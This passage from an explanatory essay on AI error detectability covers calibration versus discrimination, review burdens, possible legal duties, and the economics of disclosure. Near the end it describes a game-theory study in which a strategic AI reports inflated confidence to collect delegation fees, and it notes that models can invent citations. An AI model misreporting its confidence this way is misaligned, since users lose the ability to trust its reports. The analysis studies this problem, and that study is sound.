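# Should AI Developers Be Required to Make Model Errors Detectable?

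## What it means for an AI error to be detectable

Generative AI systems produce text, code and other content in response to a user's request. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Generative AI systems make mistakes, such as giving a wrong date, citing a court case that never happened or adding up a total incorrectly. The best-known kind of mistake is the hallucination, a false output stated as fact. Unlike a crash, a hallucination can be hard to notice because it is written in the same confident, grammatical prose as a correct answer.

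Some laws and proposals would require companies that build or offer AI to tell people that it makes mistakes, how often it does, or which answers are likely to contain one. Only the last of these helps a person decide whether to trust a particular answer.

### Fluent mistakes and the cost of checking

Close reading does not help people much in detecting errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised their confidence without improving their judgement. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old now, but the better prose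 of newer models is unlikely to have made errors easier to spot. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

So the user has to compare the answer with something outside it, which takes time. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Three quarters of those who gave a usable answer about checking said they did it at least sometimes. One person who did not check said that the point of using AI was to be quick and "that's an extra step". About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, but this doesn't help with errors that look plausible.

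Checking an AI's answer can cost far more than producing it. In the tests behind *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, an article that cost 1.4 US cents to generate with Sonnet 4.5 cost 17.9 cents to fact-check with an AI agent, about thirteen times as much. Those articles were deliberately false, so the ratio will not carry over to ordinary use. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory on this asymmetry. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing output, but the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so the amount people can afford to check comes to limit how much output is useful. They note that the first widely adopted AI products were mostly for tasks where a person can judge the result in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

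### Errors, error rates and detectability

An error is an output that fails to meet a standard independent of the model: the facts of the world, a document the user supplied, or the user's instruction. A poem mostly has no errors in this sense. Even where a standard exists, an evaluator can get it wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork and found that one of the study's answer keys was wrong. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

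Error detectability is how well a user can tell wrong outputs from right ones before relying on them, without spending more effort than the check is worth. The definition limits effort because a person with unlimited time could find almost any error. It also requires detection before reliance, since a lawyer who learns from the judge that a cited case does not exist has found the error too late. Detectability helps prevent over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong AI output when checking it would have been worthwhile.

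Detectability is separate from the error rate. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 774 AI applications, 261 of them cases of harm, and put the frequency of errors and the ease of detecting them on different scales, since a rare error that is hard to detect can still do severe damage. Anyone can see a spelling mistake in a word processor, but a fitness tracker's miscounted steps are harder to notice. If one translation tool garbles one sentence in ten so badly that every reader notices, and another gets one sentence in fifty wrong by dropping a "not", the second tool makes fewer errors but is more dangerous to use on a contract.

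A falling error rate may make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people stop looking. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system.

### Calibration and AUROC

A confidence signal is a statement or score attached to a single output to indicate how likely that output is to be right. It can be a percentage, a phrase such as "I am not sure", or a flag. Researchers judge these signals on two properties that are easy to confuse.

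A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. To calculate it, the tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

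A confidence signal can have zero calibration error and still not help users find mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give the user no reason to check one answer before another. *CALIBER* (2026) contains the same warning about expected calibration error. A company could therefore satisfy a rule requiring calibrated confidence by printing its model's average accuracy beside every answer.

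The user needs a signal with good discrimination, the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, while 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. The readers whom Steyvers and colleagues tested on ordinary model explanations scored about 0.6.

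Discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right one gets a confidence of, say, 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90, the ranking is perfect, but the model is far overconfident because only half its answers are right. The ranking is enough to decide which answers to check first, but deciding when to stop checking also requires confidence scores that match the model's actual accuracy.

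### One thousand outputs, twenty of them wrong

AUROC compares one right output with one wrong one, so it measures detectability independently of how common errors are. But it does not show how many false alarms come with each real error, which a user will notice at once. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a flag marks 100 outputs as doubtful. If 10 of those 100 are wrong, the other 90 are false alarms.

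| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Unflagged | 890 | 10 | 900 | about 1.1% |
| All outputs | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

A flagged output is nine times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Even so, 90% of flagged outputs are correct, so most checks of them will find no error. A user who checks only flagged outputs will also miss half of all errors, because those are in unflagged outputs.

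The flag's AUROC comes from counting pairs of one right and one wrong output. There are 980 × 20 = 19,600 such pairs. In 890 × 10 = 8,900 of them, only the wrong output has the flag, which is the correct order. In another 9,800, both outputs have the flag or neither does, and by convention each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (8,900 + 4,900) ÷ 19,600, or about 0.70.

The flag is useful in practice if it reduces the review burden, the share of outputs a person must check to keep undetected errors within a set limit. Assume that a check always finds the error. If the user can tolerate 10 undetected errors in the 1,000 outputs, they need to check only the 100 flagged outputs, a burden of 10%. Without the flag, they must check about 500 outputs chosen at random. If the user can tolerate only 5 errors, they must check the 100 flagged outputs and half of the other 900, chosen at random,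 for a total of 550 checks, compared with 750 without the flag. A user who can tolerate no errors must check all 1,000 outputs with or without the flag. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much a check costs and how much harm an undetected error does.

Ahuja estimated how much actual model output would need review, with an error tolerance of 1%. For models that stated no confidence, the estimate was 100%. It fell to 49% when the prompt told models to cite a source passage and state a confidence for each item, and to decline where the document gave no answer, though 3 of 20 configurations then exceeded the error tolerance. The 100% figure may overstate the review needed, because the procedure sends everything to the reviewer when it can't find a suitable confidence threshold. The configurations that stated no confidence were right 96.2% of the time overall, so checking a random three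 quarters of their output would have reduced undetected errors to about 1% on average. A bank may not want to rely on an average, but the confidence signal probably reduces review by less than the drop from 100% to 49% suggests.

### Five kinds of duty

A law can impose five kinds of requirement. From weakest to strongest, they are a general notice, a published aggregate error rate, a confidence signal on each output, sources or working that let a user check the output, and a duty to abstain or to meet a measured standard of detectability.

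A general notice is a statement, identical for every output, that outputs may be inaccurate. In the example, it identifies none of the 20 errors and does not give the 2% error rate. Most people already know that AI can be wrong; 70% of those whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The duty to give notice can fall on the developer, which built the model, or the deployer, an organisation that offers or uses an AI system in its own product or work. New York's State Assembly bill, *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), would have placed this duty on the "owner, licensee or operator". The governor vetoed it in November 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

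An aggregate error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong on a stated set of tasks. It can help a buyer choose between two systems, or a user decide whether a kind of task needs checking. But an error rate of, say, 2% doesn't reveal whether a particular answer is wrong. The rate may also mislead on tasks unlike those tested. One model in Ahuja's study was right on 92.7% of items overall, but on 31.9% when it had to reconcile account balances.

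The European Union's AI Act puts this duty on the developer, which it calls the "provider", for systems that it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to give the expected level of accuracy, and *Article 15* requires them to declare the metrics used to measure it. The instructions go to the deployer, defined in the text that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A patient or job applicant affected by the system's output may never see them.

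A confidence signal on each output gives the user information about that particular answer rather than about answers in general. In the example, the chance of error rises from 2% to 10% if the answer is flagged and falls to 1.1% if it is not. Neither figure establishes whether the answer is wrong. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one system still made 6 errors among 819 answers that it had given a confidence of 0.97 or more. That is well within what good calibration permits, so users of a well-calibrated system can still receive wrong answers marked with high confidence.

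This duty naturally falls on the developer, because the best source for the signal is the set of probabilities the model computes internally for possible answers. Steyvers and colleagues point out that users do not usually see these probabilities. A deployer can instead prompt the model to state its confidence, as Ahuja did, although earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found such statements less accurate. The deployer also controls what users see on the screen, so if a rule bound only the developer, the signal could still be hidden from them.

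Sources and working make each check easier by showing the user where to look, but they mark none of the 20 errors. Whether they should rank above the confidence signal is debatable. US rules on software that advises clinicians contain a version of this measure, aimed at the developer. To stay outside medical-device regulation, such software must meet several criteria, including one that it enable the clinician to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", as worded in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A developer can decline to meet this condition and accept regulation instead.

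A model can get its sources wrong too. When Ahuja's models had to quote the passage behind each item, about 7% of the quoted passages were not in the document. Saxena and colleagues explain that when ChatGPT drafts a legal motion, some citations may be fake, so the lawyer has to review the entire document and verify each citation, losing the time ChatGPT saved.

The strongest duty is abstention, which requires a model to decline to answer when it is too unsure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the "reject option", for which Chow worked out optimal rules in 1970 that balance the harm of a mistake against the harm of a refusal. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the two standard measures, coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). If the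 system in the example withheld its 100 flagged outputs, coverage would fall to 90% and risk would fall from 2% to 1.1%. The user would avoid 10 wrong answers but lose 90 right ones.

Abstaining to reduce errors loses more valid answers when errors are common. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its valid answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. In the extreme case, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes, a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes. A duty to abstain therefore needs to set a minimum share of questions that the model must answer, or a developer could comply by making the product useless.

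A rule could instead set a minimum score for detectability and leave the method open. Ahuja proposes an AUROC of at least 0.70 as one of four conditions for using AI in a regulated firm, and describes the conditions as one operator's view, not a standard. The flag in the example would just pass, even though it misses half the errors. It is also hard to decide which company should be responsible for the result, since the same models can pass on one task and fail on another. When Ahuja's models summarised real fund filings, 96.4% of the items were accurate, but the mean AUROC was 0.52, so the models' stated confidence barely helped identify the few inaccurate ones. A developer testing on general questions would not have found this, and the deployer, who knows the task, usually cannot change the model.

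## Economic theory of when sellers reveal bad news

A law that forces AI developers to publish their error rates is unnecessary if they would publish them anyway. In a well-known argument that grew out of a problem with used cars, economists argue that sellers reveal bad news voluntarily if certain assumptions hold.

### The market for lemons

The owner of a used car knows how well it runs, but a buyer can't tell. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose title uses American slang for bad cars, explains how this can drive good cars off the market. Good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

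In Akerlof's example, the whole market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because at any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at only three quarters of *p*.

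AI developers face a milder version of this problem. Suppose three of them have equal market shares and error rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, and buyers can't tell which is which. Buyers will expect the average, 8.7%, from all three. If the middle developer cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%, the average falls only to 7.7%. That developer gets credit for one percentage point of its three-point improvement, and its competitors get the same credit although their error rates haven't changed. The developer may well decide the work isn't worth the cost.

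Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways markets cope with buyers' uncertainty about quality. A seller who can prove a product's quality can address that more directly by publishing the proof.

### How silence unravels

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed how far this solution can go. If each of the three developers can prove its error rate at no cost, the 1% developer gains by publishing, because buyers expect 8.7% while all three are silent. Buyers then expect 12.5%, the average of the remaining two, from either developer that stays silent, so the 5% developer gains by publishing too.

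| Developers still silent | What buyers expect from silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 20% | 8.7% | The 1% developer, and also the 5% developer |
| 5%, 20% | 12.5% | The 5% developer |
| 20% | 20% | Nobody |

Whenever the silent developers differ in quality, buyers undervalue the best of them, so that developer has a reason to disclose its quality. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and buyers can then infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unraveling, and its outcome does not depend on the order in which developers disclose.

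Grossman showed that unraveling doesn't require competing sellers. Suppose a single seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. A label that reads "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. A box without a label must be empty. By the same reasoning, a buyer should take a developer's promise of an error rate "below 10%" to mean 10%.

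Milgrom modelled the sale as a game in which a salesman chooses what to report and a buyer decides how much to buy. The buyer does best by assuming that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, a ban on lying makes a duty to disclose unnecessary. But he told readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution" because the result fails once disclosure costs money.

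### When sellers stay silent

Unraveling can fail for reasons other than cost. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind unraveling and note that many markets violate them. The example of the three developers can show what happens when some of the important assumptions fail.

Testing costs can keep sellers from disclosing their quality. Suppose each percentage point in the error rate buyers expect costs a developer $1 million in sales, and a credible test costs $10 million. Lowering that expected rate from 8.7% to 1% is worth only $7.7 million to the best developer, so it stays silent and unraveling never starts. With many sellers, as Dranove and Jin explain, those above a certain quality usually disclose and the rest don't.

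Buyers must also be able to verify the figure. If they can't, the 20% developer can claim 1% too, and buyers will ignore all such claims. Grossman's solution when buyers can't verify quality is a warranty against a failure that is easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. A buyer with full cover no longer needs to know how good the car is, and a seller who offers less looks suspicious. Warranties work less well for AI because a user may never notice a hallucination and so never make a claim.

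The argument also assumes that sellers know their own quality. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having measured its error rate, and can't prove it if it hasn't. If the developer with a 20% error rate has measured it, it can keep quiet and pass for one that hasn't. Buyers then expect a silent developer to have an error rate of 11.5%.

That figure averages the developers that have no results with the 20% developer, which is hiding its results, so the worst developer looks almost twice as good as it is.

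Finally, buyers have to treat silence as bad news. If half of them instead assume that a silent developer has an average error rate, buyers' estimates for a silent developer with a 20% error rate average about 14%. If buyers never think about errors, they treat a silent developer as if it made none, and even a developer with a 1% error rate loses by disclosing it. Laboratory experiments on disclosure test this step in particular because the rest of the argument depends on it.

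Every seller in an industry can also benefit from silence. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a firm may hide its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. One reason is that better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price. If published error rates showed that two coding assistants were equally good, customers might choose the cheaper one. Dranove and Jin add that a seller with a good result today may fear having to publish a worse one later. A developer that replaces its model every few months has good reason to worry about this.

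### Shrouding, obfuscation and overload

A seller can stop short of full disclosure by publishing the truth in a way that few people will find or understand. Milgrom's paper includes a simple case in which a buyer can take in only a few facts about a product, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer with results from 20 tests and customers who will look at only three would show its best three. A rational buyer would assume that the other 17 are no better than the worst of those shown, but couldn't tell whether they are slightly worse or terrible.

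Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, asked why competitors don't expose such practices. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls and room service when they book, and spend $20 on them during the stay. These extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80. A rival could charge $100 with free extras and run advertisements warning people about the first hotel. But a guest who heeds the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by taking a taxi instead of paying for parking. If avoiding them is $10 worth of trouble, the guest's total is $90, still less than the rival's $100. The rival has then paid to educate customers who book with the first hotel, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse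 of debiasing".

Hiding the price of extras survives competition only if enough guests are naive. If three quarters are naive, the average guest brings in $15 from extras and the room price falls to $85. An informed guest pays $85 and spends $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, for a total of $95, and so stays with the first hotel. If only a quarter are naive, the room price is $95, the informed guest's total is $105, and she chooses the honest hotel instead. The threshold share of naive guests is the $10 of effort divided by the $20 price of the extras, or one half.

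The comparison with AI is loose, because a hotel earns money from its extras and a developer earns nothing from a wrong answer. A developer can save money, though, by spending less on testing and accuracy, and pass some of the saving on as a lower price. A competitor that warns people about errors may then mainly teach them to use the cheaper product and check the answers that matter. This is most likely among users who can check answers easily, such as programmers who can run the code. Someone asking about a medicine can't check as easily.

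The term "strategic obfuscation" also covers making information slow or tiring to find. Gabaix and Laibson report that finding the cost of printing on a personal Hewlett-Packard inkjet took more clicks from the printer's home page than finding any other information about it. In a study they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the printing cost when they bought the machine. They also cite Ellison and Ellison for related evidence on the pricing of extras. In models by Carlin, by Wilson, and by Ellison and Wolitzky, competing firms deliberately make searching harder.

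Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, found that a firm without competitors can have the same incentive once a law requires it to disclose. In the model, a consumer with limited attention chooses which aspects of a product to study. The firm would rather not mention an unfavourable aspect. If the law requires it to, it also mentions many irrelevant ones, which complies with the law but makes the unfavourable one harder to find. To illustrate, a reader who can study five items will certainly find the bad one in a list of five, but has only a 5% chance of finding it in a list of 100 if nothing indicates which items matter.

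Overload can also happen when no firm intends it. Persson shows that when many firms compete for the same person's attention and messages become cheap to send, the average message gets worse, and eventually sorting through them is no longer worthwhile.

### Who chooses the form of the disclosure

Most of these tactics remain legal under a duty that specifies what to disclose but not how. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of questions about contracts. A developer that has to publish "the error rate" can test the model on nine general questions for every contract question and report 3.8%. That figure is true but useless to a law firm, and the developer can put it on page 60 of a technical document.

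A developer with a low error rate on every task has no need to obscure its results through its choice of test, wording or place of publication. The developer with the most to hide gains the most from doing so. The EU's requirement to declare accuracy metrics, for example, will help deployers only as far as those metrics are relevant to their work.

Even a developer with nothing to hide may publish too much. Grossman noted that US securities law requires the issuer of a new stock to disclose every fact material to a purchaser. When something goes wrong later, buyers can sue and search the seller's records for a fact it left out, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount at the start. Grossman thought these disclosures could become so noisy that they no longer distinguish good sellers from bad ones.

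The law could also prescribe the format. Persson argues that this can prevent the flood of irrelevant facts but gives the firm a reason to complicate the product itself. If a product's value depends on many small components, a consumer who fully understands a few of them still hasn't learned enough to change their decision. A developer could complicate its product by offering a dozen models and settings, each with its own error rate, and switching between them automatically. Each label would be short and clear, but the user wouldn't know which one applied to a given answer. Persson concludes that regulators may then have to regulate product design.

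Gabaix and Laibson are also doubtful about regulation, writing that "nobody yet knows how to compel transparency". A printer's cost per page sums up most of what a buyer needs to know, but no single number sums up the fees on a bank account. Although an aggregate error rate is also a single number, it is closer to the bank fees because it changes with the task.

### The case against mandates

Even a mandate that works can be wasteful. In the example of the three developers, when the best one publishes, buyers' expectations of it improve by 7.7 percentage points. Their expectations of each of the other two worsen by about 3.8 points, so the best developer's gain comes entirely from its competitors. It would pay $5 million for a test on these terms, even though the test only redistributes money unless buyers end up with better-suited products or developers make fewer errors. Dranove and Jin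 cite a similar result by Jovanovic, who found that when cost is the only reason sellers stay silent, forcing all of them to disclose produces more disclosure than is worthwhile. This objection is weaker when sellers stay silent because buyers are naive.

A duty to publish test results also gives companies a reason to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin's example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A developer could likewise avoid testing its model on tasks where it expects the model to do badly. The law can prevent this by prescribing the tests, but then every developer has to pay for them, even if nobody uses its product for those tasks.

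Sellers may also improve the published number at the expense of qualities they don't have to report. Hospitals can raise their scores by avoiding the sickest patients, and a developer could lower its error rate by making its model decline hard questions. If the law requires developers to publish an error rate but no measure of detectability, they have reason to spend money on lowering the error rate instead of making errors easier to detect. Their models could then make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to find.

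Private certifiers are an alternative to a mandate, and a mandate could crowd them out. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 as an insurers' bureau that tested fittings and devices for a fee. *Consumer Reports* has published product evaluations since 1936. Once the government supplies an official error rate for free, fewer people will pay for a private one, even if the private test is better suited to their work. How much this matters depends on how good the private certifiers would have been. Dranove and Jin describe the conflict of interest in bond ratings, where the issuer chooses and pays the rating agency. They also cite work showing that published ratings can be biased even when each agency is impartial, because issuers shop around and disclose only the ratings they like. AI developers could likewise commission several audits and disclose only the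 favorable ones.

People may also draw false conclusions when the law requires only some sellers to disclose their errors. Suppose an AI translation service has to display its error rate of 2%, while a human translator who makes mistakes in 4% of sentences displays nothing. Some customers will conclude from the warning that the AI is riskier. This is the reverse of unraveling, because customers notice that one seller has disclosed a fault but forget that the other had no duty to do so. A rule that covered every translation service would avoid this problem, but it would cost more.

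### Which assumptions hold for AI error rates

Erlei, Cau and colleagues apply the theory to AI in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) and are pessimistic about voluntary disclosure. They point out that users often can't verify a system's quality before or even after using it, and that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while saying little about limitations.

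Cost is probably the smallest obstacle to publishing general error rates, since a developer that has already run a test can publish the result for almost nothing. Measuring the error rate on a specialised task costs more because somebody has to write the questions and establish the right answers, and Ahuja's faulty answer key shows that those answers can be wrong. Lying about the result of a public test is risky because outsiders with access to the model can rerun it, but they can't rerun a private test.

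The assumption that sellers know their quality is only partly true. A developer knows how its model did on its own tests, but often doesn't know how it does on a deployer's documents. A model can also do well overall but badly on one task, as one of Ahuja's did. Buyers therefore can't rank developers on a single scale from best to worst, although the three-developer example assumes they can.

Buyers differ widely in what they infer when a seller withholds information. A bank choosing an AI system can ask for the error rate on its own kind of paperwork, run a trial, and treat a refusal as bad news. With buyers like this, unraveling has a fair chance of happening without any law. Most individual users know that AI makes mistakes, but they may not notice which figures a chatbot's developer has left out.

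Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect withholding, which is hard even for experts. If a developer runs 50 tests and publishes 10, nobody outside the company knows that the other 40 exist. Grossman allowed that a disclosure law may seem useful when buyers have no idea what to ask, and a user who doesn't know where a model tends to fail is in that position. A regulator could name the tests and set a standard format for the results, so that a missing result would show up as a blank, which the market can't easily do for itself. The regulator might not have to make publication compulsory when the buyers are businesses, which would see the blank and draw their own conclusions. The theory gives more support to compulsory publication when the buyers are consumers who wouldn't do this, as long as the regulator and not the developer decides what the disclosure looks like.

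## Economic models of AI confidence reports and checking

A confidence signal helps only if it changes what a user does with a particular answer. Whether it does depends on how much harm errors do, how much time or money checking takes, and whether the company providing the signal gains from reporting honestly.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose again that 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. An undetected error costs the user $100, and a $5 check finds any error. Without a flag, each output has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from not checking it is $2. Since a check costs more than that, the user doesn't check any outputs, and the 20 errors cost $2,000.

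The flag in the earlier example marks 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong. A flagged output has an expected loss of $10, so a $5 check is worthwhile. An unflagged output has an expected loss of about $1.11, so the user doesn't check it. The checks cost $500 and the 10 errors in unflagged outputs cost $1,000, for a total of $500 less than without the flag.

A provider may not like reminding customers that its product could be wrong. If it suppresses half the flags, 50 outputs are flagged, 5 of them wrong. Each remaining flag is as accurate as before, so the user still acts on it and can't easily tell that others are missing. The total cost rises to $1,750. A provider that fears complaints about missed errors might do the opposite and flag 500 outputs, 15 of them wrong. The expected loss per flagged output is then only $3, so users ignore the flag and the cost returns to $2,000.

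| Flag | Outputs flagged | Errors among them | Expected loss per flagged output | Spent on checks | Lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Accurate | 100 | 10 | $10 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Half suppressed | 50 | 5 | $10 | $250 | $1,500 | $1,750 |
| Excessive | 500 | 15 | $3 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A regulator could easily rank the last two rows in the wrong order, because the excessive flag covers 15 of the 20 errors, compared with 5 for the half-suppressed flag, and has a higher AUROC (0.63 against 0.60). But at these prices users ignore the excessive flag, while the half-suppressed flag saves them $250.

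The accurate flag isn't useful to everyone either. With $5 checks, it changes behaviour only if an error costs between $50 and $450. Below that range even flagged outputs aren't worth checking, and above it the user checks everything anyway. The saving peaks at $2,000, when an error costs $250. A duty to flag outputs would therefore help many people between these extremes a lot, but do little for someone writing a birthday message or someone whose mistakes could be fatal.

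### Blind users and uneven models

The example assumes that users know the error rate on their own tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies what happens when they don't. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses "jagged" to describe models that answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks much the same.

In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the next, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). The error is zero at the known points and highest midway between them, and it averages one sixth of the distance between them. Users can't see where the known points are.

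Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the AI's known points are scattered at random, the average task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark with one question per gap would then measure half the error that users encounter.

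Suppose a walker can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres. The engineer's average of 5 metres suggests that the bridge is safe enough, but a blind user, who can't tell the spans apart, is right to refuse it. A user who can see the spans crosses the short ones and avoids the long ones. Gans calls this second user "calibrated", but she needs a signal with good discrimination, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

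A bigger or better-trained model adds known points. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the average span the blind user experiences to 3.4 metres, so she now crosses. The 4-metre spans still make up 80% of the distance she covers.

Whether a signal makes scale more valuable depends on how reliable the model already is. Gans measures this with a reliability ratio, the error a user can tolerate divided by the average error she encounters. A user who doesn't see the signal adopts the AI only when the ratio is at least 1. The table applies Gans's formulas to three values of the ratio, with an error-free answer worth 1 and not using the AI worth 0.

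| Reliability ratio | Value to a blind user | Value with a perfect signal | Added by the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 1 leaves the blind user's gain from the AI at zero but adds 0.16 for the user with a signal, so signals and scale are complements in this range. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.50 for the blind user but only 0.21 for the user with a signal, who was already avoiding the worst tasks, so signals and scale become substitutes. The last column also gives the most an organisation should pay, per task, to find out how reliable the AI is before using it. Gans concludes that mandatory review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to use blindly.

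This suggests that a developer has most reason to offer a good signal when customers would otherwise stay away. Once customers rely on the product blindly, a signal adds less to what they would pay for the product. This weakens the case for leaving signals to the market, since over-reliance is a problem among people who already rely on the product. The 0.05 figure may also be too low for high-stakes work, because it assumes that harm grows in proportion to squared error. When Gans assumes that large errors do disproportionate harm, users with a lot at stake may prefer a system with worse average performance but fewer extreme failures. On the other hand, the signal in the table is perfect, and a noisier one would leave its user closer to the blind user's position.

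Users can also learn from experience where a model works. Gans finds that this learning can be quick for narrow, repetitive jobs and slow for open-ended use. But people who stop using AI for a task because an old model failed at it may never discover that a newer one can do it.

### Error rates by task category

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a later version of the paper, proposes that providers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can weight the figures by its own mix of work. The model in the previous section was wrong on 2% of general questions and 20% of contract questions, and its developer's headline error rate was 3.8%. Given the category figures, a law firm with four contract questions for every general one can work out that it should expect an error rate of 16.4%.

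Category figures could also change what developers choose to fix. Suppose each 10-metre stretch of Gans's bridge has an 8-metre span and a 2-metre span, and a builder can add one pylon to each stretch. Wherever the pylon goes, the average span falls from 5 metres to 3.3. But splitting the 8-metre span in half cuts the experienced average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while splitting the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. A developer that publishes a single average gets the same credit for either improvement.

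This duty would be much easier to meet than a duty to put a signal on every output, and it would give businesses most of the information they need to choose a system. It would help someone reading a single answer less, because that answer may come from one of the long gaps even if its category has a low error rate.

### The Confidence Game

Gans's signal may be noisy, but nobody distorts it on purpose. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when the AI earns more by sounding sure. A user and an AI agent play a two-round game. In each round, the user has a task that she can either do herself, with certain success, or delegate to the AI for a fee.

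In the tested version, with the amounts scaled up to dollars, a finished task is worth $100 to the user, the AI's fee is $10, and doing the task herself takes effort the user values at $50. The AI succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It observes which kind it faces and reports either high or low confidence. Delegating an easy task is worth $85 − $10 = $75 on average, and delegating a hard one is worth $15 − $10 = $5, while doing either herself is worth $100 − $50 = $50. The user therefore wants to delegate only the easy tasks, but the AI collects its $10 whether it succeeds or fails.

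The AI may be honest and always report truthfully, or strategic and report whatever will bring in the most fees. It may also be able or weak, with 80% of tasks being easy for an able AI and 20% for a weak one. The user starts with a belief about each trait and revises both beliefs as she goes. She learns whether the AI succeeded at a task only if she delegated it.

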